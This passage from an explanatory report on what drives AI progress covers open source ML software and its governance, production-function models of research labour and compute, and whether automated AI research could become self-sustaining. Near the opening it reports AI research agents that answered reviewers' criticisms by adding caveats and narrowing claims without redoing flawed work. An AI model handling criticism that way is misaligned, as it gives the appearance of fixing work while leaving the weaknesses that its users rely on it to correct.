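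More resources would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the first run by finding realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a paper with weak experiments and no novel contribution.

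The test covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclosed that they had been publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress before the test. The team released the reviews so others can check its interpretation. The models were not the strongest available, and the team plans to test newer ones.

The results are consistent with Anthropic's own account that people still have the advantage in research judgment. The disagreement is over how much of AI progress requires that judgment. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster progress. The agents in their test did well at work close to running experiments and fixing what breaks.

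## Open source software among the inputs

The people and AI agents who train models rarely write all the code themselves. They build on free software written by thousands of others, but most standard lists of inputs don't include it as a separate item.

### Software, weights and datasets

Open source machine learning software is code for building, training and running models, and anyone may use, change and share it. The best-known example is PyTorch, a framework (a set of tools for describing and training neural networks) that began at Meta. Its licence allows almost any use as long as users credit the original authors.

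Published weights are the parameters of a trained model, and an open dataset is the text or pictures a model learns from. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) treats software, models and data as separate areas of collaboration, because a developer can open one and keep the others closed. In a PyTorch Foundation announcement, Joe Spisak of Meta lists ChatGPT among the projects built on PyTorch, but OpenAI keeps the weights of ChatGPT's models secret. Other companies publish a model's weights but not its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, calls an AI system open source only if its developer releases the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed description of that data.

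Downloading weights also lets a developer skip a training run that another developer paid for, whereas a developer who downloads a framework still has to pay for training.

### The code behind one training run

The 33-hour run described earlier would pass through several layers of software:

1. **Array library.** The developer's program turns text into tokens and stores them in arrays, which are grids of numbers. A library such as NumPy lets a programmer add or multiply whole grids with one line of code.
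2. **Framework.** The developer describes the model in PyTorch or a rival. For a layer that multiplies inputs X by weights W, one line is enough: Y = XW. The framework records this operation and works out the backward pass by itself. Without this feature, called automatic differentiation, someone would have to derive and program the backward pass by hand for every new design.
3. **Compiler.** This program translates the recorded operations into instructions that suit the chip, sometimes through a shared format such as ONNX. It can also merge steps. Three simple operations in a row on the same array would normally read it from memory and write it back three times. Merged into one, they do so once, which cuts memory traffic by two-thirds without changing the arithmetic.
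4. **Chip-level code.** Kernels carry out the multiplications. On Nvidia's chips they rely on CUDA, which is Nvidia's own proprietary software, so the chain is not open all the way down.
5. **Serving software.** After training, another program loads the parameters, groups requests from many users so that the chip can process them together, and returns the answers.

Many developers skip most of this by using Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that downloads finished models and adapts them to new tasks.

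### The case that this software is neglected

Langenkamp and Yue (2022), in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, argued that open source software is one of the main factors shaping the field and that researchers had overlooked it. In a summary of the work, Langenkamp and his MIT supervisor, Hadfield-Menell, noted that Dafoe's list omits the software, that Hwang wrote about hardware, and that Rosenfeld and Hestness studied data. They knew of no detailed study of the software's general effect on AI.

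Langenkamp and Yue interviewed 23 people who work with machine learning and added case studies. They identified three effects.

The first is standardisation. In 2016 several frameworks had large shares of users. By 2022 developers in the West had settled on PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. The frameworks also became more alike. TensorFlow originally required programmers to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running it, which beginners found confusing. PyTorch ran each line immediately, like ordinary code, and TensorFlow 2.0 adopted the same style. Standard tools also made it normal to start from a large trained model that someone else had published.

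The software also makes experiments easier. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on, summarises a model's weights, which can save hours of debugging. Running code line by line also lets the calculation take a different shape for each example. A Tree-LSTM, for example, processes a sentence by following its grammatical structure, which differs from sentence to sentence. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell write that such designs were unimaginable with fixed computation graphs. That is probably too strong, because a determined programmer could have written one from scratch, although few would have done so.

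Finally, the software creates communities of users who report faults, write tutorials and answer each other's questions. Some become major contributors, and the company behind the project hires them.

These interviews are good evidence of how the software helps, but they can't show by how much. *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp, 2022), the thesis behind the paper, estimates that each dollar invested in this software corresponds to at least $100 of economic value, for a total of $30 billion in 2022. That implies an investment of at most $300 million. The ratio is an average, so it doesn't show what another dollar would achieve, and it is a poor guide to the value of any single project. If PyTorch had never existed, most of its users would have chosen another free framework, and the world would have lost only the difference in value between the two.

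### Why companies pay for free software

Large companies have three business reasons to fund these projects, according to Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell. They can hire people who already know the tools. They gain influence over the projects' direction, including which chips the software supports. And the software makes their other products more valuable. For example, making models easier to train can increase demand for a company's cloud computers. Start-ups use free software to attract a community that may later become customers. Hugging Face gave away its language-model tools, then charged companies for advice and for training and running models, and by 2022 it was taking in more cash than it spent.

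Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* adds that Google and Facebook (now Meta) benefit from public research done with their tools and from a supply of engineers trained on those tools. On this view, releasing a framework can strengthen a company that already dominates its market.

Personal conviction also motivates open source work. Travis Oliphant created NumPy as a public service, against the wishes of his academic advisers. Within companies, the push to donate software to a foundation often comes from individual developers, according to *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their employers may still agree for commercial reasons, so the two explanations are compatible.

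### Does everyone use the same tools?

The argument that the software is important starts from the premise that everyone uses it. All 23 interviewees used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. In June 2022, according to the website Papers with Code, 62% of published implementations of research papers used PyTorch, 7% used TensorFlow and 1% used JAX. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) later put PyTorch's share at almost 70%.

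Those figures cover only research with public code, and only about half of NeurIPS papers had public code when Brookings wrote. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell believed the 1% understated JAX because DeepMind had adopted it. A count of papers weighs a student project the same as the code behind a leading company's model. The comparison will also be hard to update, since Linåker and colleagues already refer to Papers with Code as a former initiative. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell had predicted, with 75% probability, that PyTorch and JAX would both be among the site's top three frameworks in January 2027, but it may be impossible to check that forecast as worded.

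Still, the premise is sound if it means that nearly everyone relies on some free framework. But if every developer can download the same tool, the tool can't explain why some of them lead. Brookings makes this point about the largest technology companies, attributing their advantage over competitors mainly to their own data and to network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it).

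Shared software can speed up the whole field, though, and narrow the gaps between organizations. Suppose a usable framework takes 20 engineers to write and maintain. A start-up with 25 engineers would have five left for research, while a company with 500 would have 480, or 96 times as many. If both use a free framework instead, the company has only 20 times as many engineers for research. The start-up can do five times as much research as before, and the company about 4% more.

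It is hard to measure how much open source software has sped up the field, because chips, budgets and free tools all improved together. According to Brookings, a group of researchers in 2007 called the lack of openly available code a major obstacle to progress in machine learning. Their opinion supports the idea that the software affects the field's pace, but it doesn't measure the effect.

Software can still explain some differences between developers if they keep it private. A company may write its own kernels or programs for spreading a run across thousands of chips, and these would be part of the company effect that Mertens and colleagues found. Shared software can also affect which chip maker leads. If PyTorch works smoothly on Nvidia's chips and poorly on a rival's, the rival's chip is worth less to a developer even if its peak speed is the same.

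### Good tools and the dominance of deep learning

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell make the more ambitious claim that good free tools entrench deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) at the expense of other approaches. They compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular free tool for automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. FastDownward was awkward to install, and for most of the problems they tried, a search found no answer.

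They describe two ways this could reinforce deep learning. Researchers drift towards problems that are easy to work on. Companies also adopt tools that are reliable and well supported, which creates jobs and draws in more people. One job site listed over 15,000 openings that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and eight for automated planning.

The idea resembles Hooker's hardware lottery and has the same difficulty. Deep learning's success may be the reason it has good tools and companies are hiring. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that nobody knows how the alternatives would have developed with similar resources.

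TensorFlow and PyTorch came too late to have caused deep learning's breakthrough, which counts against the strongest version of the claim. The best error rate in the image recognition contest discussed earlier had already fallen below the human level by 2015, the year Google released TensorFlow, and PyTorch was released publicly two years later. Older free tools such as Theano and Caffe may have helped with the breakthrough, and TensorFlow and PyTorch could still have made deep learning's lead larger or longer-lasting. Poor tools also don't always drive users away. Engineers who must prove that flight software has no bugs use theorem provers, which are closely related to automated planning, because neural networks can't give such guarantees.

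A better test would be to track a neglected approach after someone funded a full-time team to improve its tools. If researchers moved to it without any new scientific result, that would be good evidence of entrenchment.

### Who writes the code

Openness doesn't mean that the work is evenly spread. In PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers, the company that ran the project wrote about 80% of the code changes made by companies, as Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*. Their data end in September 2022. Yue and Nagle counted contributions to PyTorch up to 2024 and included people with no identified company:

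| Contributors to PyTorch | Share of code changes | Share of reported issues | People reporting issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 71% | 53% | 1,191 |
| Other companies | 18% | 15% | 721 |
| Everyone else | 11% | 32% | 20,949 |

The two studies agree closely, since Meta's 71% is about 80% of what all companies contributed. The last row shows that more than 20,000 people outside the identified companies wrote little of the code but reported almost a third of the faults and requests. Some of them may work for Meta or another company but use a private email address.

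### PyTorch's move to a foundation

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that a diverse board would make decisions openly. The first members were Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

PyTorch's move allowed Yue and Nagle to separate access rights, which let people use the software, from control rights, which let someone decide its future. PyTorch was free before and after the move, so only control changed.

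Control over PyTorch matters most to chip makers. Suppose a chip maker's engineers spend a year making PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta then dropped support for those chips, the work would be worthless, and fear of this might keep the chip maker from starting it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that builds an app with PyTorch has less to fear, because nobody can take away its copy of the code.

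Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, 964 of them at 72 outside companies. After the move, participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Chip makers accounted for the increase, while participation by app developers and cloud companies didn't change. The difference between the two groups remained when Yue and Nagle compared them with contributors to TensorFlow, which Google still controlled.

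Meta's participation fell, slightly according to the paper's abstract and sharply according to its introduction. Even a small fall matters because the 72 companies wrote only about 7% of the code changes in this period, while Meta wrote over 70%. If the 25% rise applied equally to code changes, a drop of about 3% in Meta's changes would cancel it. Giving up control can therefore attract new contributors without increasing the total work on a project.

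The hold-up explanation fits the pattern well, but several facts call for caution. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the move, which gave every chip maker a new reason to support the leading framework. The TensorFlow comparison removes this effect only if the boom would have increased work on both frameworks equally. Meta also kept much of its technical control. As late as July 2024, only its employees could give final approval to code changes, and the foundation's board deals with business decisions and broad strategy. Nagle's research group also receives money from the Linux Foundation, though according to the paper the funder had no part in the study.

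### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Control of shared tools became a public issue when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it.

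Hugging Face had previously been wary of Nvidia. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, as Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official*. Nvidia has a commercial motive, since anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. In a filing described in Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?*, Nvidia stated that progress in open models could support demand for its products. Langenkamp and Yue found the same motive in other large companies.

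The purchase would give Nvidia the Transformers library and the website where people find and download models, but not control of PyTorch, where it has one seat on a shared board. Nvidia could gain from this without breaking Huang's promise. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports the worry that models on the site could run fastest on Nvidia's chips.

An open licence offers some protection, because developers could fork the Transformers code (copy it and continue it under another name) if Nvidia neglected other chips. Copying Hugging Face's website would be much harder, because its value lies in the millions of people who already use it and the files they have stored there. If Yue and Nagle are right about hold-up, rival chip makers should now put less work into making Hugging Face's software run on their products, even if Nvidia treats them fairly.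 Researchers could check this in the public record of code changes.

US officials are looking into the same risk. According to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries don't always lead to a case.

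Huang resigned in November 2026, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, so a new chief executive will have to decide how to honour his promises. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that in early December Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027.

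### Input, algorithm or condition?

Open source software fits the broad definition of an input, since developers can improve it and better software leads to better AI systems. But it does badly on the four tests set out earlier. It has no useful unit of measurement, because a thousand small code changes may matter less than a single good one. More of it also doesn't directly lower predictive error, since two frameworks that carry out the same calculation on the same data produce the same model, apart from rounding and random variation.

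Open source software is not simply part of algorithms. A library may contain a better optimizer, such as AdamW, but the optimizer would save just as much training compute if each developer had to program it from a published description. The library lets thousands of people use the optimizer the same day without understanding its details. The usual definition of algorithmic progress leaves out this contribution because it counts only savings in training compute.

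Open source software is best understood as a condition that makes the other inputs more productive. It saves engineers' time, keeps chips busier and spreads new methods faster. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell prefer a map of dependencies to a production function partly because several inputs rely on the same tools. Listing the software as a separate input therefore risks counting its benefits twice, once under its own heading and again as more productive staff or better-used chips.

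Whether open source software should count as a separate input depends on the question. Someone comparing two AI companies can usually leave out PyTorch, but not the private code each has built on it. Someone explaining why the whole field sped up after 2012 should include the free tools, even without a reliable estimate of their share. A government worried about who controls AI should consider these tools separately, because a company can gain control of a tool that everyone is still free to use.

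## How the inputs combine

The value of one input depends on how much a developer has of the others. Dafoe wanted researchers to model this with the AI production function, and asked how performance grows with training time, data and compute and where bottlenecks are likely. For a single training run, the additive loss formula gives part of the answer. Research is harder to model because nobody has a well-tested formula for how people and compute together produce better algorithms.

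### Two forms of the production function

Economists often start with the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together. With two inputs to research, it is

F = a × K^γ × H^(1−γ)

F is research effort, the amount of useful research a company does in a year. K is the compute it uses for research, and H is research labour, whether from people or AI systems. The constant a covers everything else, such as good software tools. The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1, and 1% more compute raises F by about γ percent. The weight on labour is 1 − γ, so the two weights add up to 1 and doubling both inputs doubles F. Other inputs, such as data, can be added as factors with their own weights.

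Spending gives a clue to the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget as well as it can, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third, ten times the labour would give about 2.2 times the research effort.

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily one input can replace another. A more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), leaves this open:

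F = a × [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The new term σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per worker. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. As σ approaches 0, the company has to use the inputs in a fixed proportion, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

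Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input and gives them equal weights. It then adds labour but no compute:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, multiplying labour by ten while the other inputs stay fixed multiplies effort by √10, or about 3.2. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the extra labour adds nothing. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, even unlimited labour would only triple effort.

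The column for doubled labour shows why σ is so hard to measure. Except in the extreme case of fixed proportions, the results differ by less than a tenth, so a company that has made only modest changes to its mix of people and chips learns little about σ. The same values of σ give very different results for a thousandfold increase, the kind of change that automated researchers might bring.

### A map of dependencies

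Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, summarizing Langenkamp's work with Yue, object that a production function usually treats its inputs as independent. In practice, inputs share dependencies. A better compiler, for example, gets more out of every chip and also saves engineers' time. Both K and H rise in the formula, but it doesn't show that they rose for the same reason.

An analyst can use a Wardley map, an ordered graph showing which capabilities depend on others. The analyst puts a use at the top, such as building deep learning models, and lists the capabilities it requires: frameworks, pretrained models, data and hardware. These have their own requirements. For example, PyTorch depends on a compiler such as Glow, which depends on a shared format such as ONNX, which depends on a chip such as an Nvidia GPU. The analyst then arranges the capabilities from least developed on the left to most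 developed on the right.

The downward links in Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's map show everything that would suffer if one capability failed. The capabilities on the left are the likely bottlenecks, where developers will probably turn their attention next. Based on the map and their interviews, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected work to shift from frameworks to compilers, tools for large pretrained models, and tools for handling data. They gave ONNX a 70% chance of becoming the dominant shared format, though they admit their probabilities come mostly from intuition.

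A Wardley map shows that a model needs both data and chips, but it has no quantities, so it doesn't show how far the loss falls with 10% more of either, or whether extra data can make up for a shortage of chips. A capability's position on the horizontal axis is also a matter of judgement.

The objection doesn't rule out production functions, because a formula can make one input depend on another. Cunningham and colleagues also draw their models as graphs, but they attach an elasticity to every link. They multiply the elasticities along each path, then add the results. Suppose a 1% better compiler raises effective compute by 0.5% and effective labour by 0.2% (numbers invented for this example). If research effort has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to each, it rises by 0.25% through compute and 0.1% through labour, or 0.35% in total. This method keeps the shared dependency and gives a numerical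 estimate, but it requires measuring the elasticity of every link.

### Can researchers replace compute?

How much automated research could achieve depends heavily on σ. Epoch AI has said it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research, as quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

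Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each, they collected or estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing and the amount of research compute. If companies minimize their costs, then

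ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

so the slope of a line through the data gives σ. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which means that research labour can replace compute quite easily.

They then redefined K as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Larger models need larger experiments, so the same amount of compute allows fewer tests at the scale of the newest model. With this definition, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs must be combined in a fixed proportion.

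The two results differ because the price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of an experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, companies bought so much more of it per worker that labour's share of spending fell, as expected if compute and labour are substitutes. But the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with people, they would have done so, and labour's share of spending would have risen. It fell, which suggests that experiments and labour are complements.

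Both estimates are insecure because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Getting the ratio wrong could distort both results if the true ratio changed, though not if it stayed constant. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is the main input in the second version. Because they calculated research compute from training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of its close fit.

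Whitfill and Wu's results mostly held up when they used only DeepMind's data, left out 2024 or started in 2020. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices a different way lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, which implies that the inputs are complements.

Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes σ = 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation and allows values from 0 to 0.83, but its σ describes how well one research task can replace another, so it does not measure the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,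 or both. But according to the table above, managers would have to distinguish a 36% gain from a 47% gain, so the experiments would need changes much larger than doubling.

### When automated research could sustain itself

If AI systems can do research, better algorithms also increase the supply of research labour, since the same chips can run more copies. Whitfill and Wu describe the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, here written Q, as

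yearly improvement in Q = θ × Q^φ × F^λ

θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once.

Growth keeps accelerating on fixed compute only if the total power of Q on the right exceeds 1. The following totals use illustrative values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and equal weights. If labour and compute are substitutes, effort eventually grows in proportion to Q, so the total is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and growth accelerates. Under Cobb-Douglas, effort grows with √Q, so the total is 0.9 and growth slows. If the inputs are complements, fixed compute caps effort and the total is 0.5. Growth would then accelerate only if φ itself were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then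 accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of σ by asking how strong the feedback is now. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems somewhat more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort improves algorithms again. If the loop returns more than the original 1%, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human labour. They estimate each step:

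- **From algorithms to capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 1% gain is worth about 0.065 points.
- **From capability to research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this step, so they solve for the value that would be needed.
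- **From research effort back to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.

The loop breaks even if one ECI point adds about 15% to research effort, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and made Anthropic's staff four times as productive 16 points later, as the staff reported. This implies a gain of about 9% per point. Each 1% increase in research effort therefore leads to a further increase of about 0.6%, which is not enough to sustain acceleration. Productivity would have had to rise twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach 15% per point.

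The conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all methods together. At that rate, with the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Other corrections make self-sustaining progress less likely. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only work that people do. If labour has a weight of one third in research, making staff 9% more productive adds only about 3% to research effort. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return on effort. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. On balance, the evidence favours the view of Cunningham and colleagues that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to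 keep rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* asks a longer-term question and reaches a less clear answer. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work each unit of compute yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips are spread over more work. On central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required factor of 2. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though the paper warns that this is not the probability that acceleration will happen. The uncertain rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. The model is optimistic in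 leaving out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

Forethought was more confident in its earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which finds the feedback strong enough that fully automated research might produce dramatically better systems within months. The main obstacles it names are limited compute for experiments and the time needed to train each new model, and it argues that both have plausible workarounds.

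Some evidence suggests that automated research runs out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. These costs come from one small task and a single run, so they are a weak guide to research as a whole.

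AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two stages that take equal amounts of compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces total compute by 45%, and even infinite efficiency would reduce it by only half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the stage that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

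### Progress that depends on scale

The estimate of 15% assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In the simplest version, capability = Q × C, where C is training compute, so doubling Q always doubles capability. But as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case:

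capability = min(Q, C) × C

where min means the smaller of the two. Suppose C is fixed at 10. Raising Q from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer has more compute. Under this formula, automated researchers could produce brilliant algorithms and still see progress stop.

Less extreme versions also raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They calculate that each ECI point would have to add about 18% to research effort at the first rate and about 42% at the second. If much of the past progress happened only because compute was growing, a developer with fixed compute should expect a threshold closer to 42%.

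The past may be a poor guide to progress with fixed compute, though. Researchers expected larger runs, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit them, but little reason to look for algorithms that would work best at a scale they couldn't test. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

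### Making a forecast from inputs

A forecaster can use these formulas to estimate what future models will be able to do. If a model trained on 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, Chinchilla's budget, fails at 5% of the steps in the 50-step task described earlier, it completes the whole task about 8% of the time. The forecaster can then estimate how often a model trained three years later would complete it.

1. **Project the inputs.** If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods save a factor of three a year, effective compute grows by 15³, or 3,375-fold. The main danger is that a trend changes, because money, chips or data run short.
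2. **Convert them to error.** In the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss falls with compute to the power of 0.178, so it drops to 23% of its starting value. The total loss falls only from 1.97 to 1.85. The main danger is applying a fit far beyond the runs that produced it, or to models trained in a different way.
3. **Convert error to capability.** If the chance of failing at a step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, it drops from 5% to about 1.2%, and the model completes the task 55% of the time. The main danger is that the particular skill improves faster or more slowly than the average prediction.

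Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each step matters:

| Assumption | Chance of completing the task after three years |
|---|---|
| As above | 55% |
| Compute grows threefold a year | 46% |
| Methods save a factor of 1.5 a year | 42% |
| Methods save a factor of 6 a year | 67% |
| Failures fall with the square root of the reducible loss | 29% |
| Failures fall with its square | 87% |

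The last step produces the widest range in this example, even though the forecaster knows the loss to two decimal places. Later training phases and longer answers also take effect at this step, but the calculation leaves both out.

Small differences in the second step also matter. Fogelson and colleagues, who follow the same chain from compute to loss to test scores, estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times the compute. That matches the result from Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, but the corrected constants give about 49 times. Fogelson and colleagues' distinction between measures with and without an upper limit also applies here. The percentage of completed tasks flattens as it nears 100%, but the failure rate can keep halving with each fixed multiple of compute. Someone who wants an assistant that is right most of the time will therefore stop seeing progress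 long before someone who needs a failure rate of one in a million.

### Checking a past projection

In 2018, Dafoe quoted a 3.5-month doubling time for training compute over the previous five years. It is the kind of trend a forecaster would have extended, though Dafoe didn't present it as a forecast and warned that such trends help only if they continue and if the input corresponds to results that matter.

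From August 2018 to August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the trend would have given 24 doublings, or about 17-million-fold growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite actual growth of four to five times a year, or 16,000-fold to 78,000-fold over seven years. Even compared with the higher figure, the projection was more than 200 times too high.

A forecast of ability based on compute alone would also have left out better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would have multiplied effective compute by about 2,200 over the same period. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, the total is about 170 million-fold, ten times more than the projection. The forecast would therefore have greatly overestimated physical compute but still underestimated progress. The size of the underestimate is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely,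 but the example shows that a forecast of ability can come out roughly right because its errors partly cancel, and that checking only the final result would hide them.

Dafoe wanted forecasters to state explicit models that yield many testable predictions, rather than make occasional guesses and revise them informally. Recording the projected compute, loss and test scores separately would meet this aim, because each projection could then be tested on its own.

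### Overhang

Smooth trends in the inputs can still produce a sudden jump in results. Dafoe explains this with a function that takes the smallest of its inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0. Raising X to 1 removes the bottleneck, and progress jumps to 1. Before the jump, Y and Z were an overhang, a reserve that was useless until the missing input caught up. Dafoe lists several kinds, including a hardware overhang, which is a stock of chips that developers could repurpose after a breakthrough in algorithms. An insight overhang consists of powerful algorithms that no one has found yet. A data overhang could be the world's digitized science textbooks, before any system can learn from them.

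How much research effort jumps depends on how easily the inputs replace each other. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute but only one unit of research labour, and AI systems suddenly raise the labour to 100. With equal weights, research effort rises 100-fold if the inputs must be used in a fixed proportion, tenfold under Cobb-Douglas, and less than threefold if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58. The rise is smaller when inputs are easy to substitute because the company could already make good use of its chips with little labour.

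People who expect compute to limit automated research should also take overhang seriously, because both follow from a low σ. Automating labour would bring a large jump if labour is the scarce input today, followed by a halt once compute became scarce, but it would bring little if compute is already the scarce input.

Neural networks are the best historical example. When GPUs made large networks practical, developers could draw on reserves of both decades-old algorithms and millions of pictures on the web. Chips bought for AI are less likely to build up this way, because leaving them idle costs too much. Large reserves are more likely in things people made for other reasons, such as gaming hardware and web pages.

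There could also be an overhang of algorithms that need more compute than anyone has. In the formula min(Q, C) × C, a developer with Q at 1,000 and C at 10 has such an overhang, and doubling compute would raise capability fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that there is much of an overhang today, since researchers rarely develop methods that they lack the compute to run or test. Automated researchers working with fixed compute could create one if they kept proposing methods for larger machines.
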